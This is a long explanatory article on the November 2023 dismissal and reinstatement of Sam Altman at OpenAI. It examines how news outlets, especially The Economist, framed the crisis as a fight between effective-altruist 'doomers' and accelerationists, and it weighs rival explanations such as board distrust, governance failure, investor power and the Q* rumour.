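# The November 2023 OpenAI board crisis told as doomers versus accelerationists

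## What happened at OpenAI in November 2023, and who were the groups in the story?

OpenAI is the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced generative AI to a mass public after its release in November 2022. On Friday 17 November 2023, the company's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday night, after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave, the board had agreed to take him back. The directors gave almost no reasons in public, and many journalists and investors explained the affair as a fight between effective altruists, or "doomers", who feared that AI might destroy humanity, and accelerationists, or "boomers", who wanted AI sooner. Critics of this account say it crowded out people who study the harms AI does now and tied AI safety as a whole to effective altruism, which was in disgrace after the fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange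 FTX.

### Five days in November

The directors voted on Thursday 16 November, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a later retelling by the education company DeepLearning.AI. According to Axios' *OpenAI chaos* (2023), one of OpenAI's co-founders texted Altman that night to ask him to join a video call the next day, and the company asked its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, about replacing him. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, learned of the decision about a minute before everyone else.

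In the notice OpenAI (2023) published on Friday, the directors wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They gave no example. Murati became interim chief executive. The directors also removed Greg Brockman, a co-founder and the company's president, as chairman of the board, but they expected him to stay on as an employee. He quit that evening.

On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff in a memo that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, safety or security practices. The directors still declined to be specific. (Helen Toner, one of the four who voted for the dismissal, testified in 2026 to "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause, as Newsday reported.)

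Murati, meanwhile, had begun working to bring Altman back. She told a Bloomberg conference in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart had she not acted, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (Phoenix Tech, 2026). On Sunday 19 November the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video-streaming site Twitch. Shear accepted the post and promptly said that the board had handled Altman's removal "very badly", according to Good Morning America's *4 days from fired to re-hired* (2023).

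Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. OPB's *Ousted OpenAI leader Sam Altman joins Microsoft* (2023) reports that Nadella posted this just before 3 a.m. Eastern time on Monday. It was still Sunday night in California, so timelines of the crisis disagree about the date. In the same statement, which Microsoft (2023) reproduced on its blog, Nadella said that Microsoft remained committed to its partnership with OpenAI and looked forward to working with Shear.

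In an open letter on Monday, OpenAI employees called on the board to resign and reinstate Altman and Brockman. They warned that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had assured them there were jobs for everyone. "Your actions have made it obvious that you are incapable of overseeing OpenAI," they wrote (InformationWeek, *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*). By evening, 95% of the roughly 770 employees had signed, according to Tech Brew (2023).

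Murati signed, and so did Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman. He posted that morning, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions." His reversal left three directors opposed to almost the entire company.

Late on 21 November, Pacific time, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, would chair a new board with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. D'Angelo had voted to dismiss Altman and was the only member of the old board to stay. The choice of three men drew immediate criticism. OpenAI formally reinstated Altman on 29 November and gave Microsoft a non-voting observer on the board. Altman did not regain his own board seat at that point, and the new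 directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened.

### Why four votes were enough

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders had pledges of $1 billion and expected to spend only a small part of it in the first few years, according to the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos*. By 2019 they had concluded that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks, would take billions of dollars in computing power, so they set up a for-profit company underneath the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) described it as a "capped-profit" company, in which the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in and anything beyond that would belong to the nonprofit. Investors agreed in writing that the company's obligation to its charter came before their returns. The nonprofit's board controlled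 the whole structure, and Microsoft, which put in about $13 billion, had no board seat.

The bylaws, which date from January 2016, let a simple majority of directors add or remove members, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say over Sam Altman*. Shareholders had no vote. In November 2023 the board had six members: Altman, Brockman and Sutskever from inside the company, and D'Angelo, Toner and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley from outside. Four votes were now a majority, but they would not have been enough earlier that year, when the board had nine members. The other three, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, left during 2023.

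The directors had full legal control of the company but very little practical power over its staff. During the crisis, the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine wrote, in a passage that Fortune (2023) quoted, that the board could keep controlling OpenAI forever, but that this would achieve little if everyone followed Altman to Microsoft. The structure changed in October 2025, when the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated mission alongside profit, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation.

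### The groups and where they overlap

*Effective altruism* (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill is one of its founders, and Open Philanthropy was for years its largest funder. Much of the movement's money goes to global health and animal welfare. A growing share has gone to reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. AI is one of the main concerns.

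The movement's second very rich patron in 2022 was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, who said he had gone into finance to give his earnings away. His foundation's Future Fund committed more than $100 million in grants, some of it for work on AI risk. FTX collapsed in November 2022 with roughly $8 billion of customers' money missing. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy on 2 November 2023, fifteen days before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman.

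*Effective accelerationism* (e/acc, pronounced "ee-ack") is named in parody of effective altruism. Its adherents want AI and other technology developed as fast as possible and oppose most regulation of it. A pseudonymous account, Beff Jezos, announced the movement in a tweet in May 2022, according to RealClearBooks' *Tech Strikes Back* (2024). In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the account's owner, writing as beff, based the idea on physics. He argued that life arose as a process by which matter rearranges itself to capture energy, and that growth and intelligence carry that process further. *Forbes* identified him in December 2023, after the crisis, as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The well-known investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan put "e/acc" in their social media profiles.

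The *AI safety camp* consists of researchers and advocates who mainly want to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI. It includes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the danger since the early 2000s, the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive. The *AI ethics critics* are mainly concerned with harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, badly paid and distressing data work, the taking of other people's writing and art, and the concentration of power in a few companies. Timnit Gebru, who left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a research paper, founded the Distributed AI Research Institute to study these harms. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and the AI Now Institute in New York study similar problems.

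These groups overlap. EA money pays for a good deal of AI safety research, and people from EA were involved in OpenAI almost from the start. Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, sat on its board by 2017. Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, and McCauley had been a trustee of an EA charity. Even Shear had a slight connection, a cameo in Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, which reporters found within hours of his appointment. But Hinton and Bengio came to their fears through their own field, late in long careers, and not through the movement's philosophy. The two-camp story makes it easy to assume, wrongly, that everyone who worries about catastrophe is an effective altruist.

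The supposed opponents also share some views. Accelerationists and the safety camp both expect AI to transform the world, but they disagree about whether to slow it down. Ethics critics dismiss talk of extinction as fantasy because they think it distracts from corporate misconduct, and accelerationists do so because they think it holds back progress. Ethics critics and the safety camp often both want governments to set binding rules for AI companies, and Bengio helped write a declaration on responsible AI in Montreal years before he warned of extinction.

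### The quarrel of spring and summer 2023

For most of 2023 the press followed a different argument, between two groups that were both alarmed about AI. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Bengio and Elon Musk signed it. The letter's drafters supported their opening claim about the risks of AI with a footnote to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues on the hazards of large language models.

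Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, replied on 31 March that the letter focused on hypothetical minds and left out exploited workers, mass data theft and the flood of synthetic text and images. They thought that talk of all-powerful machines served as advertising for the companies and shifted responsibility from the people who build a system to the system itself. Instead of a pause, they asked for rules forcing companies to disclose their training data and take responsibility for what their products do.

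Hinton left Google at the start of May to speak freely about the dangers of AI. When CNN asked him about Gebru's earlier warnings, he said her concerns were less "existentially serious" than machines becoming cleverer than people and taking over. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, who had organised protests at Google when she worked there, found it stunning that anyone could refuse to call harms to Black people, women and precarious workers "existential".

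On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio, Altman and Sutskever signed it. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, added that societies can manage several risks at once and need not choose between addressing extinction and addressing bias. *Nature*'s editors disagreed in June, asking people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI was already doing damage.

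The insults reflected a disagreement about whether warnings of extinction draw attention away from harms AI already causes. They do if public concern about AI is fixed, and the people who lose out include those wronged by a faulty benefits algorithm. But Hendrycks had the better argument if concern about one danger makes people more willing to hear about another. Neither side offered much evidence at the time. A regular newspaper reader in the autumn of 2023 would have read about Gebru and Bender as one side in the main public argument about AI, and about accelerationists, if at all, as a curiosity of Silicon Valley Twitter.

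### Andreessen's list of enemies

Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, did much to change the second half of that. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published on 16 October 2023, a month before the crisis, he said he believed in accelerationism, which he defined as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". His moral argument was that slowing AI down would let people die from disease, car crashes and pandemics when AI could have saved them. He called such deaths "a form of murder".

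Under the heading "The Enemy" he described a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and listed the names it had gone by. The first was "existential risk". Later ones included "sustainability", "social responsibility", "tech ethics", "risk management" and "trust and safety", the usual name for the departments that deal with abuse on online platforms. He added that his enemies were bad ideas, not bad people. The first two "patron saints" he named at the end were the accounts of Beff Jezos and bayeslord, another founder of e/acc.

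Andreessen therefore also saw two sides, but he put the ethics critics on the opposing side along with the people who feared extinction. The hostility was mutual and older than his manifesto. When Jezos launched the movement in 2022, Gebru called its adherents "absolutely bonkers". One investor's essay cannot represent the views of a whole online movement, much of it anonymous. But an account that treats effective altruists as accelerationism's only opponents leaves out people whom its most prominent backer had named as adversaries only a month before the crisis.

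### Altman's own record

Altman does not fit the accelerationist label well. In 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In May 2023 he told a US Senate committee that the technology could go "quite wrong" and proposed a government agency to license the most capable models. Two weeks later he signed the statement on extinction. When he was dismissed, O'Brien (2023) described him for the Associated Press as a sought-after voice on the promise and dangers of AI.

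He also released products so quickly that the rest of the industry rushed to keep up. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March. Altman did not sign the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause, and he complained that it lacked technical nuance. On 6 November 2023, eleven days before the board dismissed him, he presented a faster, cheaper GPT-4 and a tool that let anyone build a custom chatbot at OpenAI's first developer conference.

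Both halves of Altman's record fit a view that he and his co-founders had put in writing. In the 2019 announcement of the for-profit company, they warned that AI systems might pursue goals their operators never intended, and said they planned to invest billions of dollars in trying to build safe AGI themselves. Ethics critics could read that as marketing, and accelerationists could read it as timidity. In a message that OpenAI published on 29 November, after his return, Altman promised to invest further in safety and thanked Shear, the man the board had chosen to replace him, for his "dedication to AI safety". Altman had reasons to be gracious while repairing relations after the crisis, so his thanks are weak evidence of what he believed.

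## How did news coverage turn a dismissal into a fight between two camps?

The press first repeated the board's own explanation. At 1 p.m. Pacific time on Friday 17 November, The Information, a subscription site that covers the technology industry, published a news briefing headlined "OpenAI Ousts Sam Altman for Misleading Board". At 7:13 that evening it published another, "OpenAI Leaders Split on AI 'Safety' Before Ousting Altman", and added beneath the headline that the split "could explain" his abrupt exit. The directors had given no further reasons in those six hours, but OpenAI had called a meeting of all its staff, and the site's reporters had a transcript.

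### Friday night to Sunday

The fuller article, which The Information (2023) headlined *Before OpenAI Ousted Altman, Employees Disagreed Over AI ‘Safety’*, made a weaker claim than the briefing. According to people with knowledge of the situation, the dismissal "followed" arguments among employees about whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough. At the staff meeting, at least two employees asked Sutskever whether this was a "coup" or a "hostile takeover". Some employees took the question to mean that Sutskever may have thought Altman was commercialising the software too fast. They were interpreting a question, not reporting a reason Sutskever had given. He answered that the board was "doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit", which the journalist Max Read repeated in his newsletter. That answer is consistent with a dispute about either safety or honesty.

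Bloomberg's *OpenAI Altman Ouster Followed Debates Between Altman, Board* (2023) went further the same night, reporting that Altman had clashed with directors, especially Sutskever, over how fast to develop generative AI, how to sell it and how to limit its harms. That account came from one anonymous person with direct knowledge. The article also reported that Altman was trying to raise tens of billions of dollars from Middle Eastern sovereign wealth funds for a chip company, and that Sutskever and his allies on the board disliked his use of OpenAI's name to do so. Sutskever's responsibilities had shrunk a month earlier, and he had appealed to the board about it. Any of this could have led the directors to lose confidence in Altman, even if nobody disagreed about human extinction.

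On Saturday The New York Times and The Washington Post both tied the quarrel to a movement. The Times, in an article that Deccan Herald republished as *The fear and tension that led to Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI*, cited three people familiar with Sutskever's thinking, who said he increasingly feared that the technology was dangerous and that Altman was paying too little attention. Two of them added that he objected to his diminished role. The article then drew a much broader conclusion from the vote, that nobody in the technology industry could still ignore a "philosophical movement devoted to the fear of AI". It noted that Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism and to the rationalists, an overlapping community with similar fears about AI, and that Sutskever was coming round to those beliefs. It reported no such ties or beliefs for D'Angelo, whose vote was needed for a majority.

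In the Post, *Sam Altman’s ouster at OpenAI exposes growing rift in AI industry* (De Vynck, Tiku and Verma, 2023) said that the schism between Altman and Sutskever "mirrors a larger rift" and described a "near-religious movement" to keep AI under human control. It also reported that D'Angelo, in a January interview with Forbes, had ruled out OpenAI ever joining the five biggest technology companies. That is a view about how large and commercial OpenAI should become, and a person could hold it without having thought about extinction.

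Both papers also had the memo in which Lightcap, the chief operating officer, blamed "a breakdown in communication" and ruled out the company's safety practices as the cause. They printed it below their passages on the rift. Lightcap was not a director, and he told staff that senior executives were "completely surprised" and still trying to understand the decision, so his account was not conclusive. But the memo was one of very few documents about the cause that reporters had that day, and it was evidence against an ideological explanation.

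Fortune named the two sides on Saturday afternoon. In *Silicon Valley leaders are calling Sam Altman’s firing the biggest tech scandal*, Lichtenberg and Ivanova (2023) described tension over OpenAI's nonprofit origins as "one leading early theory" and said it overlapped with a schism between "accelerationists" and "doomers". They cited no inside sources, relying instead on Bloomberg, Kevin Roose of the Times and the technology journalist Kara Swisher. They repeated Bloomberg's account of a clash over pace, products and harms but left out the chip company. They hedged throughout, going no further than "it's possible" in their last paragraph.

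Twenty-one hours later, the coverage was less hedged. Lichtenberg (2023), in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*, acknowledged that nobody outside knew the exact reason for the dismissal, but wrote that multiple reports pointed to "exactly these kind of worries". He wrote that the tension between accelerationists and doomers had been part of OpenAI's structure before "exploding". He presented posts by Andreessen and other investors and founders, several of whom already blamed the doomers, but no new witness.

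The best-sourced version came from Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic, who interviewed ten current and former employees and published on Sunday. They called the dismissal "the culmination of a power struggle between the company's two ideological extremes", a line quoted in *A tale of two camps* (Goudarzi, 2023). Three days later, Hao explained the split in an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *The Saga at OpenAI*. She said some people had joined OpenAI to build products, while others had joined because a nonprofit was in charge and could halt the products if necessary. Both groups thought ChatGPT had proved them right. The product group saw a commercial triumph, while the other group saw 100 million people using the system in ways nobody had planned, some of them abusive. The division eventually reached the leadership.

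Then Hendrix asked whether anyone yet knew exactly why the board had fired Altman. "We have no idea, absolutely no idea," Hao said. She could not tell whether Sutskever had led the move or merely delivered the message. Ten interviews are good evidence that employees disagreed, but they show little about what four directors said among themselves. And if the staff had split into two camps, it is odd that 95% of them signed a letter demanding Altman's return, though some may have signed because they feared for their jobs and shares.

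### The Economist's doomers and boomers

The labels that stuck came from The Economist. Its article *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split* (2023) appeared on Sunday 19 November under the line "Doomers and boomers are fighting for AI dominance", and the editors updated it on Monday to include Microsoft's job offer to Altman.

The Economist conceded in its second paragraph that the board's reasons were "unclear" and repeated two rumours, one about Altman's side projects and one about commercial expansion at the expense of safety. Three paragraphs later, it called the affair "the most dramatic manifestation yet of a wider divide in Silicon Valley". The paragraphs in between cover Shear's appointment and Microsoft's offer, which have no bearing on the board's motives. The article describes Andreessen's views on AI but neither names nor describes the four board members who voted to remove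 Altman: Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo.

The magazine defines doomers as people who believe that AI poses an existential risk if left unchecked and "hence" want stricter regulation. It defines boomers as people who play down the danger and stress the progress that AI could bring. Each definition ties a belief about the distant future to a position on regulation, so neither covers someone who wants strict rules for other reasons. Two months earlier, the security expert Bruce Schneier had divided the same debate into three groups in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (Schneier, 2023). One group was made up of people alarmed by the practical problems that chatbots and deepfakes were already causing.

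The Economist then attached a philosophy to each side, but was more careful about the doomers. It wrote that "many" of them are "influenced by" effective altruism, and gave the example of Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI to start a rival company, Anthropic. Boomers, it wrote without the "many", "espouse" effective accelerationism. It reasonably named Andreessen as their leader, then listed apparent sympathisers: Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist; the AI researcher Andrew Ng; and the start-ups Hugging Face and Mistral. Its evidence was that they had argued for less restrictive regulation, but plenty of people oppose a licensing scheme without accepting Beff Jezos's ideas about thermodynamics and the purpose of life. The article therefore attributed the beliefs of a small and largely anonymous online movement to a large part of the industry.

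In this account, OpenAI itself "straddles the divide" because a nonprofit with a safety mission controlled a business that needed enormous sums of money. Altman "seemed to have sympathy with both groups", calling for guardrails while releasing ever more powerful models. This is the article's most accurate description of him, and it weakens the two-camp explanation, since either camp would have had less reason to remove someone who partly shared its views.

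The second half of The Economist's article, which later retellings mostly dropped, is better than the first. It argues that the camps also have different commercial interests. Doomers tend to be well-funded early movers with proprietary models, who might gain from rules that hold back competitors. Boomers tend to be smaller firms that are trying to catch up and prefer open-source software. The article cites two exceptions, Meta, a giant that gives its models away, and Apple, which barely mentioned AI.

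By that commercial test, however, Altman was a doomer. His company had moved first and kept its models closed, and the magazine cited his request to Congress for regulation as an example of the doomers' push for stricter rules. The test therefore puts Altman on the same side as the directors who dismissed him. It may well explain a good deal about the lobbying over AI regulation in 2023, but it cannot explain his dismissal on 17 November. The article moves from one to the other without acknowledging this.

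### What the frame selects

Scholars of journalism call this kind of selection framing. Most of them start from a definition that the political scientist Robert Entman proposed in 1993. Under this definition, framing an event means picking out some aspects of it and making them more prominent, in a way that promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it morally and what to do about it. Journalists can do this without reporting anything false.

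The Economist describes an industry that cannot agree on how dangerous its product is. It attributes the disagreement to two philosophies and underlying commercial motives. It mildly criticises both sides, saying their "culture wars" have proved damaging. It proposes no remedy and says only that the outcome of the struggle will shape regulation.

The Daily Beast's opinion piece *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* filled the same four slots much more harshly. In its account, the problem was that a "tiny group of doomsayers" had "hijacked" the company, the cause was a "reactionary ideology", and the remedy was closer scrutiny of the group's influence elsewhere. The writer said that all the remaining directors had links to effective altruism and gave evidence for McCauley, Toner and Sutskever. He gave none for D'Angelo and instead discussed Shear, who had not been on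 the board and had no vote. He also quoted the Lightcap memo's denial of malfeasance as a sign that the board's stated reason was a pretext, but omitted the part of the same sentence that ruled out safety as a reason.

If reporters had stayed with the board's notice, they would have filled the four slots quite differently. The problem would have been a chief executive who misled the people supervising him, the cause would have been his conduct, and the obvious next question would have been what he had said and to whom. The two-camp frame, in both its mild and harsh forms, replaced that question with one about what the directors believed, which was far easier to answer from public sources. A reporter could look up Toner's former employers in minutes, but only a handful of people knew what Altman had told the board.

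### How the labels travelled

National Public Radio took the vocabulary from The Economist. In NPR's *People disagree about the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence*, which aired after Microsoft's offer to Altman, the presenter Michel Martin credited the magazine and asked her only guest, David Kiron of MIT Sloan Management Review, to define the terms. He said doomers were people who saw technical challenges in AI, expected bad actors to manipulate it, and worried about its effects on creativity, learning and human relationships, but he did not mention extinction. Within days of the article, "doomer" had come to mean more or less anyone worried about AI. Martin then asked whether the US government, which was trying to put guardrails around AI, was a doomer too. Kiron thought it was trying to take a middle position.

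In South Korea, The Asia Business Daily's *Altman Dismissal Crisis as Result of Culture War* retold The Economist's article. Goudarzi's piece in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists is dated 20 November but also covers Altman's return the following day. She wrote that it was unclear what had led to the dismissal, then explained the two camps by quoting The Atlantic and The New York Times. She added that Altman had published a joint post in May 2023 calling for governance of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities. He wrote it with Brockman, who later resigned over the dismissal, and Sutskever, the director who told Altman he was being dismissed.

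News outlets repeated much of the same evidence for the two-camp story, so a reader who had seen it in a dozen places by the middle of the week could reasonably have thought the evidence was growing. Fortune relied on Bloomberg's single source and on the Times, NPR on The Economist, and the Bulletin on The Atlantic and the Times. Most of the original reporting came from five newsrooms. All five relied on unnamed sources, and nobody outside those newsrooms can tell how much their sources overlapped.

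As the story spread, some writers became more certain. The Nation's *How Sam Altman Ran Afoul of the Keepers of the AI Faith* called the departure "less a managerial dispute than a religious schism". After Altman's return, The Free Press described "a fight over the soul of Silicon Valley" with effective altruists on one side. Axios was milder, writing on 22 November that a "culture clash" inside OpenAI mirrored the public's own anxiety about AI.

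The GDELT Project's *Tracking Media Coverage Of OpenAI On TV News Over The Past Year* found that the dismissal produced the biggest burst of cable coverage of OpenAI or Altman in twelve months. Business channels mentioned them more than general news channels did, except that Fox Business was roughly level with CNN. The affair was also the top story on The New York Times's home page for a while, according to Dempsey's *AI X and the rest*. These measures show how much attention the crisis received, but not what share of the coverage explained it as a fight between two camps, which the GDELT Project did not try to count.

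### Other explanations in print that week

In posts that The Daily Beast quoted, Swisher wrote that a "profit" side of OpenAI that wanted speed was at odds with a "nonprofit" side that wanted caution. Of the competing explanations, this was the easiest to merge with the story of doomers versus accelerationists, and most writers did so by assuming that anyone who defended the nonprofit's mission did so for fear of extinction. D'Angelo's remark to Forbes suggests that at least one director may have had other reasons.

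Others blamed bad governance. On Sunday morning The Information reported that Third Point, a hedge fund with a large holding in Microsoft, had accused the board of "stunningly poor governance". Lichtenberg reported that the investor David Sacks wanted directors with "skin in the game" and an ordinary company in place of the nonprofit. On Tuesday The New York Times described a board that had been quarrelling for more than a year, notably over who should fill its empty seats. The programmer Simon Willison (2023), who summarised the article on his blog, called it the first reporting he had seen with even "a glimmer of an explanation".

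A small, deadlocked board can fall into crisis without any ideological dispute, but the two explanations are compatible. Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board* combined them. It first explained how departures had shrunk the board to six, then discussed the movement's money and former board seat under the heading "The power of effective altruists". On this view, the departures gave a few people with EA connections far more influence than anyone had intended.

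The board still said it did not trust Altman. Its second statement of the weekend, which the Australian news site Crikey quoted, complained of his "behaviour and lack of transparency in his interactions with the board". On Monday Shear said publicly that he had checked the reasons before taking the job, and that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The Times then reported a quarrel between Altman and Toner. In October Toner had co-written a paper that seemed to criticise OpenAI's approach to safety and praise Anthropic's. According to Futurism's summary of the Times report, Altman reprimanded her by email because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI at the time. He wrote that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight".

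Distrust of Altman is the explanation that fits the story of two camps least well, because a director who expects AI to cure cancer has as much reason as a doomer to want an honest chief executive. Reporters often combined the two explanations anyway. The dispute over Toner's paper could be mistaken for an ideological one because the paper was about safety, but Altman's complaint was that criticism from a director would hurt the company while regulators were watching.

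A different kind of story focused on investors' power, which explained Altman's return on Tuesday better than his dismissal the previous Friday. The Information had reported by Saturday afternoon that investors were trying to get him reinstated. In her conversation with Hendrix, Hao called Nadella "the hidden king in all of this" and pointed out how much of Microsoft's sales pitch for its cloud business depended on access to OpenAI's models. Her larger complaint was that a tiny group had settled the matter behind closed doors while almost everyone else in the world watched. A writer could easily combine the two stories, using ideology to explain the dismissal and money to explain the return. The Gazelle's *Microsoft Scores Temporary Coup at OpenAI* (2023) instead called "accelerationism vs. altruism" a misguided narrative that had handed OpenAI's experts to Microsoft "on a silver platter".

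The last rival theory came from Reuters, which reported, citing anonymous sources, that a research advance called Q* (pronounced "Q star") might have played a part in the dismissal. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023), the system could apparently do basic mathematics without outside help, which some observers took as a step towards AGI. Several other sources soon disputed both the size of the advance and its connection to Altman's removal. Scientific American's *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* mentioned the theory and, in the same sentence, the reports refuting it.

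The claim about Q* suited the two-camp story better than anything else in print that week. The story held that the directors acted out of fear of AI, but it didn't explain why they acted on that particular Friday. An alarming discovery in the laboratory would have explained the timing. The claim had little support, and its convenience was a reason to treat it with extra caution.

### Altman as an accelerationist

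Coverage that described a fight between two camps needed a leader for each, and it cast Altman as the leader of the accelerationists. Lichtenberg and Ivanova gave him that role because of a remark he made on stage at the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco the day before his dismissal, when he compared AI to "the Star Trek computer I was always promised". They reported that he also said he understood the doomers' concerns, but still concluded that he had "confirmed himself in the accelerationist camp".

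It would have sounded odd a few weeks earlier. That weekend, Interconnects' *OpenAI’s shakeup and opportunity for the rest of us* recalled that OpenAI had used Altman to deliver its message about AI safety and to defend keeping its research closed, against critics who wanted AI open for all to inspect. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who worries a great deal about catastrophe from AI, wrote in *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend* that this was "not a pure 'doomer vs. accelerationist' story". He pointed to Altman's testimony in Congress and his signature on the extinction statement. Altman had also helped create the structure that let the board dismiss him, and OpenAI had spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4.

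The label fits Altman in a looser sense. He launched products quickly and raised money constantly, and Hao described him and Brockman to Hendrix as start-up people by habit. But in this sense "accelerationist" means only someone who ships products fast, not someone whose philosophy opposes effective altruism. Coverage of the crisis tended to place Altman in the accelerationist camp using the loose sense, then explain the camp's beliefs using the strict one.

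### Why the story was easy to write

The dismissal became a story about two camps mainly because the board said so little. Editors needed several articles a day about a spectacular event, but the board had given an official reason without an example. Bloomberg reported on the first night that users of Manifold Markets, a website for betting on predictions, were already betting on the cause. Meanwhile, people with a stake in the outcome were promoting their own versions to reporters and on social media. Hao told Hendrix it was "really unclear who is driving the narratives" in the leaks.

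The terms for the two camps were also already in use. "Doomer" was a familiar insult, e/acc had been circulating since 2022, and Andreessen's manifesto was a month old. Readers who had followed Bankman-Fried's trial already knew of effective altruism and had probably formed an opinion of it. OpenAI's odd structure, in which a charity controlled a business, seemed to match the two sides of the quarrel.

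The employees' letter also alleged, as Columbia Journalism Review reported, that the board had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed would be "consistent with" its mission. To anyone inclined to see the board as a doomsday sect, this sounded almost like a confession. It was also a hostile party's account of a private conversation, and the board may have been making a legal point, since the directors had a duty to serve the nonprofit's purpose, not to keep the company alive.

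An ideological fight is also more fun to read about than a dispute over whether a chief executive was honest with his board. Few journalists admitted this, but Read (2023), in *The end of business class AI doomerism*, wrote that his first reaction to the dismissal was "something like … relief", because it would give him material for weeks. The year before, the collapse of FTX and Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter had kept his newsletter going for nearly three months and brought in several hundred paying subscribers.

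### What critics of the coverage said at the time

Some writers noticed the two-camp framing at the time. Crikey observed that analysts, lacking information, had fallen back on context, and that the firing had ended up "jemmied into the fight between tech's optimists and doomers". A few paragraphs later, the same article presented the crisis as part of "an increasingly bitter ideological battle" between accelerationists and a "grab bag" of altruists and rationalists. Its more original point was about monopoly. US antitrust cases against Google, Meta and Amazon were dragging on, and the author feared that regulators would repeat their mistakes with the internet when dealing with AI.

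In *What does OpenAI’s rapid unscheduled disassembly mean for the future of AI?*, written for Nieman Lab, which covers the future of journalism, Benton (2023) treated the crisis as mismanagement. He compared it to Tronc, as the Chicago Tribune's owner was called during a period when it was widely ridiculed. His joke relied on the board having put an $80 billion valuation at risk in a weekend, not on any philosophy.

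Even Columbia Journalism Review, which critiques the press, used the two-camp frame. Its article of 30 November was rightly sceptical about Q*, but it described "two schools of thought", with many effective altruists in one and LeCun's accelerationists in the other. It called the tension between Toner and Altman a microcosm of the wider one and concluded that the accelerationists "appear to have won the day".

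People further from the news business objected more sharply. Hendrix, who edits a site on technology policy, suspected that the story helped OpenAI, because talk of a dismissal over runaway technical progress, along with rumours of a breakthrough, made the company's products seem "both powerful and fearsome". Dempsey, who writes about libraries, argued in December that the contrast between huge rewards and existential risk moved attention to an undefined future. It left out matters on which libraries and other users already had to make decisions, such as what data had gone into the models, whose hidden labour had helped to build them, and how the companies' services differed. By 18 December, Quillette's *To Accelerate or Decelerate AI* (2023) was attributing the story of an effective altruist "tribe" on OpenAI's board to "the more lurid accounts of the affair".

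## Who promoted the story of a coup by effective altruists?

People who wanted Altman back had an obvious interest in saying that effective altruists had seized OpenAI. *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?*, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in The Newyorker in April 2026, reports that one of his advisers insisted they had, and describes a campaign that Altman and his allies ran from his house in San Francisco. It is harder to tell whether the campaign created the story or only repeated one that reporters already had.

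### The campaign at Altman's house

Farrow and Marantz interviewed more than a hundred people close to Altman and spoke to him more than a dozen times, according to WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*. They mainly examined whether he could be trusted. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) summarised their whole article without mentioning the campaign.

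Altman flew home on the day of his dismissal and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". Mowshowitz quoted his account at length in *OpenAI #16*. Altman recalled stopping work in the "war room" at six each evening for a round of Negronis and telling everyone to relax. He added that his phone records showed more than twelve hours of calls a day. Altman has also said that he meant to accept the dismissal until other people began fighting it, a claim Mowshowitz thought hard to reconcile with the scene at the house.

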